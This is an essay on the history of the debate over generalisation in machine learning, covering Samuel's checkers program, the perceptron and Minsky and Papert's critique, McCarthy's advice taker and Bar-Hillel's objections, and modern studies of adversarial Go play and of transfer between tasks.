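# Generalisation in Machine Learning: The Debate from 1959 to the Present

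## What the word generalisation covers

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on cases that did not appear in training. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples or practice rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and people nearly always build one to handle cases they did not have during training. A spam filter that recognised only the messages in its training set would be useless. Since the late 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM got a computer to improve its own game of checkers, researchers have disagreed about how far a machine's success at one thing is evidence that it will succeed at others.

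Part of the difficulty is that the word is ambiguous. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews work on language-processing systems. It counts over 1,200 papers in one archive, over five years, that mention generalisation in the title or abstract, and finds little agreement on what good generalisation looks like. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of the word: the process of forming a rule from examples, the resulting rule, and the use of that rule on new data. Disputes about what a machine will be able to do mostly concern the third meaning, and the answer depends on what kind of new data the speaker has in mind.

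A task is a kind of problem together with a standard for judging answers, such as choosing moves in checkers, judged by who wins. A training example is a single case that the learner uses to adjust itself, such as a position paired with the move a strong player made. A test example is a case that the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only to measure performance. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including how often it produces each kind. If the examples come from games between club players, for instance, many will be positions from common openings, and almost none will be endings with five kings against two.

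### Five questions about one checkers program

Suppose a program has learned checkers from many games and now wins most of its matches. Someone who asks whether it generalises may be asking any of the following.

1. Does it play well in positions it has not seen?
2. Does it play well against a new style of opponent?
3. Does it play well in positions that combine familiar motifs in a new way?
4. Does its training help it learn chess?
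5. Could the same method, trained afresh, learn something unlike a game?

A checkers program needs some success in unseen positions to play at all, because the game has far more positions than any training set. To test this, the experimenter usually shuffles the collected positions, trains the program on most of them and measures it on the rest. Hupkes and colleagues recount that this random split was also the common way to test generalisation in language processing for decades. Ilievski and colleagues describe mathematical theories that specify when a rule learned from a random sample will probably make few errors on further cases from the same source. They add that no guarantee exists in general for cases from a different source. A good score on the held-back positions therefore supports a prediction about more positions from the same sort of games, but not about positions from other sorts.

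A new opponent can produce the other sort, since the opponent makes half the moves and so strongly influences which positions come up. This is a distribution shift, meaning that the cases met later come from a different source than the training examples. The best-known demonstration comes from Go, a game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by steering play until KataGo left a large ring of its own stones open to capture. The second program itself loses to human amateurs. Human experts then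 copied the ring strategy and beat several superhuman programs with it.

More training did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of KataGo whose training included ring positions. This version never lost to the original attacker, but after the attacker was trained further, it won 92% of games. Even after nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, a new attacker beat the final defender 81% of the time at one setting, though it did worse when the defender searched more deeply. The attackers were trained to find weaknesses and could query the victim's network, so these win rates do not estimate how KataGo would perform against an ordinary opponent. They do show that a program can be superhuman on average and still make a blunder that a novice could learn to avoid.

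Even a program that held up against every opponent might never have faced a new combination of familiar aims. It may know how to give up one piece in order to take two, and how to keep men on the back row so that the other side cannot make kings, without ever having met a position in which the two aims conflict, since ordinary games may not produce one. An experimenter has to control the training set to test such cases. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) did this for chess in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a neural network to predict the move chosen by Stockfish, a very strong conventional chess engine, after removing from the training set every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as a board with three white queens. They then tested the network on positions of that kind.

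| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, held back from training | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one type than a normal set has | 97% | 30% |
| Constructed boards with 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90% | 2% |

The network's ability to make legal moves held up much better under the change than its ability to choose good ones. Mészáros and colleagues take the legal moves as evidence that it had learned the rules in a form that can be recombined, which seems reasonable. The quality of its moves is harder to measure. Counting only matches with an engine's first choice misses other good moves, and on puzzles with a single good answer the drop was slight, from 70.5% to 67.7%. But on the constructed boards, the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 14% of the time, which the scoring method can't explain.

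If the checkers program also learns chess, its checkers training may produce transfer, which is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Researchers can measure transfer by giving the checkers-trained program and an untrained copy the same amount of chess practice, then comparing how well they play. If the checkers-trained program plays worse, the transfer is negative. Even broad skill at checkers does not show whether the training will help with chess, because everything the program knows might concern diagonal moves and jumps. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) discusses transfer in programs modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for learning board games by self-play. Such programs have become superhuman at a variety of games, but researchers generally train a new network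 from scratch for each one. Earlier attempts to carry a trained network from one game to another had limited success, but the paper reports various cases in which it worked.

AlphaZero is thus an example of a general method, a procedure that people can use to train a separate system for each of many tasks, rather than one trained system that does many tasks. Whether a method is general is a separate question from whether the systems it produces transfer to other tasks. Training on checkers might well help a system play chess, since both games have a board, alternate turns and captures, but that would be no reason to think that self-play could teach a machine to translate letters, a task with no opponent or winner. Conversely, a method might learn translation well when trained afresh on translated texts, even if the network it had produced for checkers was useless for translation.

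### Thorndike, Woodworth and the idea of transfer

Psychologists were arguing about transfer long before machine learning existed. An old belief in education held that studying hard subjects such as Latin and geometry strengthens the mind in general, so that pupils observe and reason better in everything else. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), two psychologists in New York, tested the idea behind this belief in a series of three papers, *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They measured an ability, trained a different one, and then measured the first again, which is still the standard procedure.

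In the experiment they describe most fully, Thorndike and Woodworth asked people to judge the areas of pieces of paper. The test pieces included 13 rectangles of nearly the same shape and 27 triangles, circles and irregular figures in the same range of sizes. Each subject then practised on rectangles alone for one to two thousand trials, guessing an area, looking up the true area and noting the error. By the end, the average error was between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres on the practice rectangles and between about 5 and 21 on the other shapes. Four of the six subjects had improved on the other shapes and two had got worse, one of them by 75%.

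A change of size could reduce the benefit of practice as much as a change of shape. In the second paper, a subject, W., practised judging lines of half an inch to an inch and a half until his error fell to 22% of its earlier level, but his total error on 28 lines of 6 to 12 inches rose from 7.5 inches to 11. Another subject, T., improved about as much on the short lines but not at all on the long ones. Other results were better. Subject C., for example, practised on lines of 6 to 12 inches, and her error on lines of 15 to 24 inches fell to 29% of its earlier level. All her earlier errors on the longer lines had been underestimates, so a habit of guessing higher could have produced much of the gain.

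Gains of that sort fit Thorndike and Woodworth's explanation that practice in one activity improves another only where the two share "identical elements". The element might be a mental standard, such as a rectangle known to be 49 square centimetres against which to judge a triangle, or a habit of allowing for one's own bias. In the third paper, Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, then tested them on other pairs of letters. Accuracy improved most for *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, which each share a letter with the practised pair and were tested on pages laid out like the practice pages. Thorndike and Woodworth also argued against the older belief that practice strengthens a general power of attention or discrimination. If it did, the benefit should have appeared widely and fairly evenly, because everyone trained on the same plan,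 but it appeared only in some people and some tests.

The evidence was thin by later standards. Thorndike and Woodworth tested only a handful of subjects, and they themselves thought the individual results too unreliable to support special conclusions. They also pointed out a larger gap, which was that they had measured how well people did on a single test after training, not whether training in one thing helps people *learn* another thing faster. The question about checkers and chess is about this faster learning, and a defender of Latin could still have claimed it as a benefit. The explanation based on shared elements also has a weakness, since with enough ingenuity one can find a shared element after almost any success. Researchers working on machines can sometimes avoid this problem by stating the shared elements beforehand. When Soemers and colleagues moved a network between games, they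 first matched the parts of its input that mean the same thing in both, such as the part recording where a player's pieces stand, and used those matches to copy the trained values across.

### How developers train a language model

The present debate centres on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word, and the training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers so that the one that actually came next gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can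 check. The model produces many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the checker compares the answers with the known result or runs the code against tests, and the training procedure makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely.

All five questions apply to such a model, but they are harder to answer than for a checkers program, whose owner can list every position it trained on. Hupkes and colleagues complained that developers often do not publish the training data of large models, so outsiders cannot tell whether a supposedly new test item was in it. Tasks are also harder to separate, because a single model now translates, writes code and answers legal questions, and some of its skill at each may come from training on the others.

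Models are improving at mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and forecasters have to decide how much improvement to expect in work where no program can. If training on checkable problems carries over to other work, scores on those problems are a fair guide to future progress elsewhere. If it carries over as poorly as practice on rectangles did to triangles, each kind of work will need its own training and will improve on its own schedule.

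## Learning programs in 1958 and 1959

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (July 1959), Samuel described two ways to make a machine learn. The first was to start with a randomly connected network of switches and train it by reward and punishment. Samuel thought this should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off because the networks people could then build were tiny compared with animals' nervous systems. The second was to build a highly organised system that learned only certain specific things. It would need reprogramming for each new application, but it would run on the computers of the day.

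Samuel took the second course. He picked checkers because its rules are definite and known, winning is a clear goal, and the number of pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. He noted that many economically important problems lack definite rules.

### How the checkers program chose a move

The program could play by looking ahead even before it learned anything. It worked out its own possible moves from the current position, the opponent's replies to each, and so on, usually to a depth of at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately. It looked further, up to a limit of 20 moves, along any line where a capture was pending, because a piece count in the middle of an exchange is misleading.

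The program then scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply with the lowest score for the machine. Suppose one move allows replies worth +7 and −10, and another allows replies worth +3 and +4. The first move is worth −10 and the second +3, so the program plays the second. The score carried back to the current position, here +3, is its backed-up score.

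To score a position, the program multiplied each of several measurements of the board by a weight and added the results, a sum Samuel called the scoring polynomial. One measurement was mobility, which compared how many squares each side could move to. Another was piece advantage, in which a king counted for one and a half ordinary men. Samuel did not let the program alter the piece-advantage term, because that term defined the program's task. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have steadily improved at give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces.

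### Rote learning

In the simpler of Samuel's two learning procedures, the program stored the positions it met in play with their backed-up scores, each computed by searching, say, three moves ahead. When a later three-move search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score, in effect looking six moves ahead. It could then store the new result, and another search might extend the lookahead to nine. The stored positions could therefore improve the program's choices in positions it had never seen, if its search reached a stored one.

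When the program had two kings against one, nearly every position was a win, so the procedure rated every move equally good and gave the program no way to choose the moves that made progress. Samuel solved this by reducing a score slightly for each move it was carried back, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one. To save storage, he also had the program discard positions it rarely looked up.

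Rote learning did not change the scoring polynomial, so Samuel had to choose its four terms and their weights in advance. He tested several versions on recorded games by checkers masters. For each master's move, he counted the legal alternatives that the program rated lower, *L*, and those it rated higher, *H*, and computed (*L* − *H*)/(*L* + *H*). A program that never rated another move above the master's would score 1. The worst version scored about 0.2, and the one he adopted scored about 0.6.

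After many games against itself and against people, including several masters, Samuel's program had about 53,000 stored positions. It played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He estimated that a significantly better middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions, or more than a million, which would take far too much playing time to collect.

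### Learning by generalisation

Samuel's other procedure saved storage by keeping only general conclusions from experience, in the form of an improved scoring polynomial. He gave the program 38 possible terms, besides piece advantage, and it used 16 at a time. During self-play, one copy of the program, Alpha, revised its terms and weights after each move, while the other, Beta, kept the same polynomial for the whole game.

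Alpha had no external measure of whether a position was good. Samuel therefore treated the look-ahead score as more reliable than the polynomial alone, because the further ahead a program searches, the less the quality of its polynomial matters. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had saved for the position at its previous turn with the backed-up score of the current position. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the earlier position had probably been better than its score, so the terms that had counted in its favour should have more weight and those that had counted against it should have less.

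The following example uses invented numbers and the rules of Samuel's first tests. Suppose the pieces are level and only two other terms matter.

| | Mobility | Centre control |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's advantage | +2 | −3 |
| Old weight | 8 | 4 |
| Contribution to the score | +16 | −12 |
| Old correlation with delta | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| New correlation with delta | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| New weight | 8 | 2 |

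The saved score is 16 − 12 = +4. If the backed-up score at the next turn is +10, delta is +6. The program keeps a running correlation for each term, which records how often the sign of the term's contribution has matched the sign of delta. Mobility's sign matched this time, so its correlation moves one sixteenth of the way towards 1, from 0.36 to 0.40. Centre control's sign did not match, so its correlation moves one sixteenth of the way towards −1, from 0.28 to 0.20. The program then gives the largest permitted weight, 8 in this example, to the term with the highest correlation and scales the others by powers of two. Mobility's correlation is now twice that of centre control, and under Samuel's rule a ratio of at least 2 but less than 3 makes its weight four times (2²) as large. The earlier position would now score 16 − 6 = +10, matching the backed-up score. In a real game, one adjustment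 would seldom close the gap exactly.

Alpha also removed terms whose correlations stayed low and replaced them with terms from the reserve list. But a polynomial is not necessarily good just because its earlier and later scores agree. Samuel pointed out that a program could get perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, since their number never changes. The fixed piece-advantage term ruled out that solution.

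In the first 28 games of self-play, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play was extremely poor at first, but by the end people were calling it a better-than-average player. The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. One cause was bad play by the opponent, which made Alpha's earlier positions look better than they were. Samuel made the program respond less strongly to positive deltas and bring in new terms less often, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. He warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's improvements for some of the second series. Wins over another version of the same program are also weak evidence of how well it would play against people.

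The two procedures had nearly opposite strengths. The program that learned by generalisation played weak and unconventional openings but a good middle game, where positions vary too much for stored positions to help much. After 28 games, it still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner, which requires a specialised technique. Samuel proposed combining the two procedures.

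### From checkers to other situations

Samuel's abstract ends by claiming that the principles of learning he had verified are "of course, applicable to many other situations". His experiments tested them only in checkers. The results showed that the program could improve its play in new positions and compete with decent amateurs, which bears on the first two of the five questions about a checkers program. Samuel did not try the learned weights in another game, or rebuild the program to test the same procedure on a different problem.

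The list of terms is a particular reason for caution. Samuel supplied them all himself and found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He could not define some of the concepts that checkers experts seemed to use. Anyone applying the method to another problem would therefore have to find suitable terms first, and that might be most of the work. Samuel's conclusion is more careful than his abstract. He writes that such learning schemes "may eventually be economically feasible" for real-life problems, and expects that people will have to build in some existing expert knowledge.

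### Learning without a chosen subject

Others were trying to avoid tailoring a program to its subject. R. M. Friedberg ran his experiments on an IBM 704, the same model of computer that Samuel used. In January 1958 The Harvard Crimson quoted his reasons. He argued that if a machine was ever to translate languages, practise a profession or direct an organisation, people had to either reduce these activities to an exact science or develop a machine that could do things without precise instructions.

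Friedberg wanted the machine to write its own program. His procedure tried many programs, recorded which ones succeeded and, for each place in the program, favoured the instruction that had appeared there most often in successful programs. This method assumes very little about the task, but it gives the machine little guidance, since an instruction that helps in one program may be useless when the instructions around it change. Friedberg reported limited success. In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North tried to improve the machine and compared it with versions that did not score instructions. *Some experiments in machine learning*, a conference paper from March 1959, reports that the original technique took hundreds of thousands of attempts and was far from a feasible way to program a computer.

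Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was closer to the random network that Samuel had in mind. Rosenblatt (1958) introduced it in the magazine of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory as a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". He also presented it that November at a symposium on the mechanisation of thought processes in Teddington, near London. A perceptron receives an image on a grid of points, which researchers call its retina. Each of a set of fixed units examines some of the points and gives an output of 0 or 1. The machine multiplies these outputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold:

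*a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*f*ₙ > *t*

Here each *f* is the output of a unit, each *a* is that unit's weight and *t* is the threshold. When the machine gives a wrong answer during training, the procedure adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely.

The weighted sum is much like Samuel's scoring polynomial. But Samuel chose his measurements for checkers, while Rosenblatt usually connected his units to the retina at random, so that the same machine might learn many different patterns.

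The perceptron's ability to generalise was more limited than the announcement suggested, and Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that Rosenblatt openly admitted this. A simple perceptron grouped images by how much they overlapped on its retina, regardless of their geometry. If it had learned to respond to a square on the left, it could respond to another square in nearly the same place, but that learning did not help it recognise a square on the right that touched none of the same points. Rosenblatt called recognising the distant square "pure generalization" and said that the simplest perceptrons could not do it. Someone who tested a perceptron only on slightly shifted squares could easily and wrongly conclude that it had learned what a square is.

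### What a perceptron cannot learn

Rosenblatt reported that if some set of weights gives the right answer for every image, a perceptron's training procedure will eventually find such a set. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT accepted this result. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* they describe the perceptron as able to learn any discrimination within its potential ability, but they wanted to know what that ability included.

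In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert compare two properties of a figure that both look simple. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and connected if it is all in one piece. A perceptron can test for convexity with units that each examine only three points, because any figure that is not convex contains two points with a point between them that lies outside the figure. No set of such small checks can establish that a figure is connected.

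Minsky and Papert prove this first for perceptrons whose units each see only a small region. Three long horizontal bars, one above another, illustrate the proof. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go to the top, the bottom bar is unattached and the figure is disconnected. Moving either link to the bottom connects all three bars. Moving both leaves the top bar unattached, so the figure is disconnected again.

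Suppose the perceptron classifies the first three figures correctly. With both links at the top, its total must not exceed the threshold; suppose it is 1 below. Moving either link alone must raise the total above the threshold; suppose each move adds 2. Since the bars are too long for any unit to cover both ends, moving both links adds 4, which puts the total 3 above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Other numbers give the same result, because if each increase is enough to cross the threshold alone, both together are too. More training cannot help, since no weights classify all four figures correctly.

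Larger units can avoid the limitation in this proof, but the resources they require grow quickly. Minsky and Papert show that on a retina of 100 by 100 points, recognising connectedness requires units that each examine many hundreds of points. So many units of that size are possible that a modest random selection is unlikely to include the right ones. For some patterns, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows faster than exponentially with the number of points, and for some the training time does too. A guarantee that training will eventually succeed is then of little practical use, since trying every possible setting would also eventually succeed.

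*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) gives *Perceptrons* a smaller part in ending the first wave of work on neural networks than the usual story does. Groups at Stanford and elsewhere were already in difficulty by the mid-1960s, and some had moved on to other work. Minsky and Papert had also argued against perceptrons for years before they published the book, partly because they thought the work was drawing money away from better projects. Olazaran also examines how people came to read the proofs as a judgment on neural networks in general. Olazaran attributes that reading largely to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols by rules, and cites the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s as evidence that the proofs allowed other readings. The mathematics seems to support this, because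 the theorem about the bars concerns a single layer of adjustable weights, and later networks have many.

Minsky and Papert did not object to learning machines as such, but argued that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". Their example of a success was Samuel's program, whose terms suited its task. They considered the counterexample that people seem able to learn almost anything, but replied that people start with a highly structured brain, grow up in a culture that guides their learning, and still need many years to become so versatile.

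## The exchange between McCarthy and Bar-Hillel

Minsky and Papert's demand for prior structure had a forerunner at the 1958 Teddington symposium, where Rosenblatt presented the perceptron. John McCarthy, a mathematician at MIT, proposed there that people should give a program its knowledge as sentences and let it deduce what followed from them. His paper *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) describes such a program, the advice taker. McCarthy later called it probably the first paper on logical AI, which uses logic to represent a program's knowledge and not just as the subject the program works on.

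Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli linguist and philosopher, spoke first in the debate on the paper. In the printed *Discussion of the Paper*, he says that the paper belongs in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", a publication that the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed. The US National Science Foundation had recently commissioned Bar-Hillel to report on research in machine translation. In *The Representation of Knowledge and the Relevance of Biological Models*, which gives a history of the symposium and its sometimes boisterous debates, Cobb (2023) treats Bar-Hillel's remarks at Teddington as the first presentation of the criticisms in that report.

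Sources disagree about the date of the symposium. McCarthy's electronic reprint gives December 1958, and an earlier version of the same file gives December 1959. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for *Proceedings of National Physical Labroatory Synosium 'Mechanisation of Thought Processes' Volume 1* gives 24 to 27 November 1958, as does the Bodleian Archives' *Symposium on the Mechanization of Thought Processes, 1958-1959*, a file of papers that belonged to Christopher Strachey, one of the participants. The November dates are therefore almost certainly right. The proceedings came out in 1959, in two volumes of nearly 1,000 pages according to *The First International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence*. Strachey's file also contains transcripts of his remarks, which he received for correction before publication. If other speakers had the same chance, the printed debate may be tidier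 than the spoken one.

### The advice taker

McCarthy's ultimate aim was a program that learns from experience as effectively as people do. He thought existing programs could learn only the kinds of changes their programmers had anticipated. For example, Samuel's checkers program could adjust the weights of the measurements Samuel gave it, but McCarthy argued that no existing or proposed method could discover the principle of the opposition in checkers.

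The opposition is an advantage of timing in the endgame. When opposing pieces approach each other, the side whose turn it is to move will have to give way, and a skilled player can work out in advance which side that will be. The principle covers many positions that may have no arrangement of pieces in common. A programmer could add it to the scoring polynomial as a new term, but then the programmer would have made the discovery instead of the program.

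Friedberg's method of searching through arbitrary programs avoids this limit in theory, because some program exists for any behaviour a computer can produce. McCarthy objected that interesting behaviours are extremely rare among all possible programs, and that a small, useful change in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the program. He compared this to an animal whose genes were a set of blueprints, so that a random alteration would usually produce a wart, parts that failed to meet, or a drawing from which nobody could build an animal.

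McCarthy concluded that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. If a system has no simple way to represent an idea, it is unlikely to find the idea by trial and error. Telling the system the idea is one way to check whether it can represent it. McCarthy therefore wanted to first build a program that could take advice, and then work on learning.

The maxim has not held up well as a general rule about learning. KataGo became superhuman at Go although nobody can explain a principle to it in words. But KataGo also illustrates McCarthy's worry, since its developers could not fix its weakness against the ring attack by telling it that a surrounded ring is in danger.

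The advice would mostly take the form of statements about the world, which McCarthy contrasted with the commands that make up an ordinary computer program. Commands run faster and assume no previous knowledge in the machine. A statement can be combined with whatever the machine already knows, its meaning depends less on the order in which statements are given, and the person giving it needs to know less about the machine's current state. For example, someone who tells a colleague that the lift is out of order does not have to list every plan the colleague should change.

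McCarthy wrote that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a sufficiently wide class of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning, since it covers drawing conclusions but not perception or judgment. It also does not specify how wide the class must be.

### The airport example

McCarthy illustrated the proposal with a person who is sitting at a desk at home and wants to go to the airport. The person's car is also at home. The advice taker is supposed to deduce from its starting statements, or premises, that the person should walk to the car and drive it to the airport. The table gives the premises specific to this kind of problem. In each rule, the conditions are to the left of the arrow and the conclusion is to the right. In the rules for walking and driving, words such as "start" replace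 McCarthy's letters.

| Premise | Meaning |
|---|---|
| at(I, desk); at(desk, home); at(car, home) | I am at my desk, and the desk and the car are at home |
| at(home, county); at(airport, county) | My home and the airport are in the county |
| at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z) | If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z |
| walkable(home); drivable(county) | People can walk around the home and drive around the county |
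| walkable(area), at(start, area), at(end, area), at(I, start) → can(go(start, end, walking)) | If the start and end of a trip are in the same walkable area and I am at the start, I can walk to the end |
| drivable(area), at(start, area), at(end, area), at(car, start), at(I, car) → can(go(start, end, driving)) | If the start and end are in the same drivable area, the car is at the start and I am at the car, I can drive to the end |
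| did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y) | After going from x to y by any means z, I am at y |
| want(at(I, airport)) | I want to be at the airport |

McCarthy added three general rules that would apply to almost any problem of this sort. If a situation permits an action and the action has a certain result, the action can bring about that result from that situation. Two such actions can be joined into a plan when the result of one is the starting point of the other. If a plan leads from the present situation to something the person wants, the machine should take the first step.

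The deduction then runs roughly as follows.

1. The desk and the car are both at home, home is walkable and I am at the desk, so I can walk from the desk to the car.
2. Once I have walked there, I am at the car.
3. Home and the airport are both in the county, the county is drivable and the car is at home. So if I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport.
4. Once I have driven there, I am at the airport.
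5. Walking to the car and then driving therefore leads from my desk to the airport.
6. I want to be at the airport, so the machine concludes do(go(desk, car, walking)).

The last line is a command, and the program acts on it as soon as it deduces it.

A deduction routine can easily handle sixteen premises that somebody has already selected. McCarthy realised that a machine with ordinary knowledge would have to find those premises among everything else it knew, and that running the routine on its whole memory would take far too long. He wrote that any intelligence the advice taker had would lie in the procedures that choose the premises, not in the routine that draws conclusions.

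McCarthy tentatively proposed attaching a list of facts to anything about which the machine had something specific to record. For most Americans, for example, the number 1776 would have such a list, because they associate it with the American Revolution, but 3812 would not. Given the goal of being at the airport, the machine would first look for facts listed under that goal. If it found none, it would look under the more general goal of being somewhere, where it would find the rules about walking and driving, and then under wanting anything at all, where it would find the general rules about plans. It would collect facts about particular places by looking up the origin and the destination and working outwards. McCarthy had not worked out all the details, and he hoped to formalise these search rules in another paper before anyone started to program the system.

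### Bar-Hillel's objections and McCarthy's replies

Bar-Hillel first objected to McCarthy's use of "at". McCarthy had written both at(I, desk) and at(desk, home), so Bar-Hillel took the word to mean roughly "part of, or right next to". But nearness is not transitive. If every house in a street is next to the following one, then under McCarthy's rule the first house would be next to the last, and eventually everything would be next to everything. McCarthy replied that he was not trying to capture the English word and had used "at" only as a convenient label for the relation between a place and a smaller place within it.

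That relation is transitive, but the reply does not fix the example. About forty years later, in *Getting to the Airport*, Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues re-examined the exchange and agreed with Bar-Hillel on this point, because a person sitting at a desk does not occupy a part of the desk. They repaired the premise by letting "desk" stand for the space immediately around the desk, a solution they admitted was ad hoc. Bar-Hillel had therefore found a real error, but fixing it did not require changing the approach.

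Bar-Hillel also complained that the example left out time. Whether the plan is good depends on when the person is at the desk, when they have to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast the car goes. McCarthy replied, as he did to several other complaints about realism, that he had offered the example to think about the kinds of reasoning involved, not as a practical problem for the program to solve. Lifschitz and colleagues add that the example did represent time to some extent, since the "did" in one of the rules separates the state after an action from the state before it. But McCarthy's notation could not express carrying out several actions in a row, which is a serious gap because the solution has two steps.

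Bar-Hillel's more fundamental objection was that he could not see how "walk from your desk to your car" could follow from the premises by sound deduction, since a taxi might be cheaper or the person might decide to cancel the flight. McCarthy answered that he intended the logic to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises. He added that the machine was supposed to conclude only that it should start walking, not that the person was at the airport.

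This answer misses part of the difficulty. McCarthy's last rule turns the first step of any successful plan into a command. If somebody adds premises about taxis, the machine can deduce both that it should walk to the car and that it should telephone for a taxi, and the rules give it no way to choose. Lifschitz and colleagues compare this with algebra. If 5 is a solution of an equation, the unknown number need not be 5, since the equation may have other solutions. Later planning programs therefore look for any plan that satisfies the description of the problem, instead of trying to deduce that one particular plan should be carried out. The user can ask for a shorter or cheaper plan.

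Bar-Hillel said his major question was about McCarthy's claim that nearly all the premises would already be in the memory of a machine that could find its way around as well as a person. He thought the claim hardly worth making if it meant only that a machine needs a person's knowledge to behave like a person. McCarthy explained that he had wanted to rule out a form of cheating. He could have made the problem trivial by including the statement that it is possible to drive from home to the airport. But if the county has *n* known places, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such statements, one for each pair. For 100 places that makes 4,950, and people clearly do not remember them all.

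This part of the exchange comes closest to generalisation in the machine-learning sense. One rule about driving within a county covers thousands of trips that nobody has listed, just as a good scoring polynomial covers positions that nobody has stored. But a person supplies McCarthy's rule, whereas Samuel's program had to adjust its polynomial from experience.

### The relevance problem

Bar-Hillel's most lasting objection was the relevance problem. He asked how a machine, even if it somehow had countless millions of facts in memory, would choose as premises those that bear on the problem at hand. He doubted that there could ever be a program which, given any problem, would divide all the facts in the universe into the relevant and the irrelevant. He judged this 10¹⁰ orders of magnitude harder than writing a program to find proofs in elementary logic, as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had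 been doing. He presumably meant only that it was very much harder, and he accused McCarthy of jumping over the difference in a cavalier way.

One of Bar-Hillel's supporting arguments was weak. He said that people often fail to find the relevant premises, and that he saw no reason to expect machines to do what people find difficult. But computers in 1958 already did long calculations that people found difficult, so how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether a machine can do it.

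He also set the standard higher than the advice taker needed. To get to the airport, a machine has to find enough facts for a good plan, but it doesn't have to classify every other fact in the universe. McCarthy's filing system was meant to let the machine do this by looking under a few headings and ignoring everything else.

A heading helps only if whoever files a fact can foresee the problems it will bear on. Suppose the machine's memory holds, under sport, the fact that a marathon will close the city centre on Sunday. A search under "being somewhere" and "driving" will not find it, and the machine will recommend a blocked road. Filing the marathon under driving as well would fix that case, but almost any fact can affect a journey in some circumstances, and a list of them all would be nearly as long as the whole memory. The filing system would probably work for routine trips and fail on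 unusual ones, where people rely most on common sense.

McCarthy did not address this in his reply. He described Bar-Hillel's major point as the question of which premises were in memory, and answered that question. Bar-Hillel had called it his major question early on, but at the end of the debate he said his major point was the size of the gap between McCarthy's programme and a solution, and he had just used the choice of relevant facts to show how large it was. The two men may have agreed more than they noticed. McCarthy had already written in his paper that the machine's intelligence lay in the choice of premises, and Bar-Hillel was saying that McCarthy had left the part requiring intelligence for another paper.

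### Selfridge's intervention

Oliver Selfridge, who also presented a paper at the symposium, objected to both of them. He thought Bar-Hillel treated deductive logic as sacred. He said that people reach useful conclusions from false premises all the time, and that he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct ones. For Selfridge, the important question was whether McCarthy could get the program to work and, if it failed, whether he could fix it with small changes, which nobody knew yet. Selfridge also criticised McCarthy for taking deductive logic as given, because he thought a machine would have to develop it.

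Bar-Hillel replied that this defence was irrelevant if McCarthy still meant the advice taker to reach its conclusions by faultless deduction. Selfridge answered that he was defending McCarthy and not his programme. McCarthy then asked whether "programme" meant a bunch of cards or "a project that you get money for". Bar-Hillel said that he meant the technical sense and that his criticisms were purely technical. Selfridge replied that a technical objection does not make an idea half-baked.

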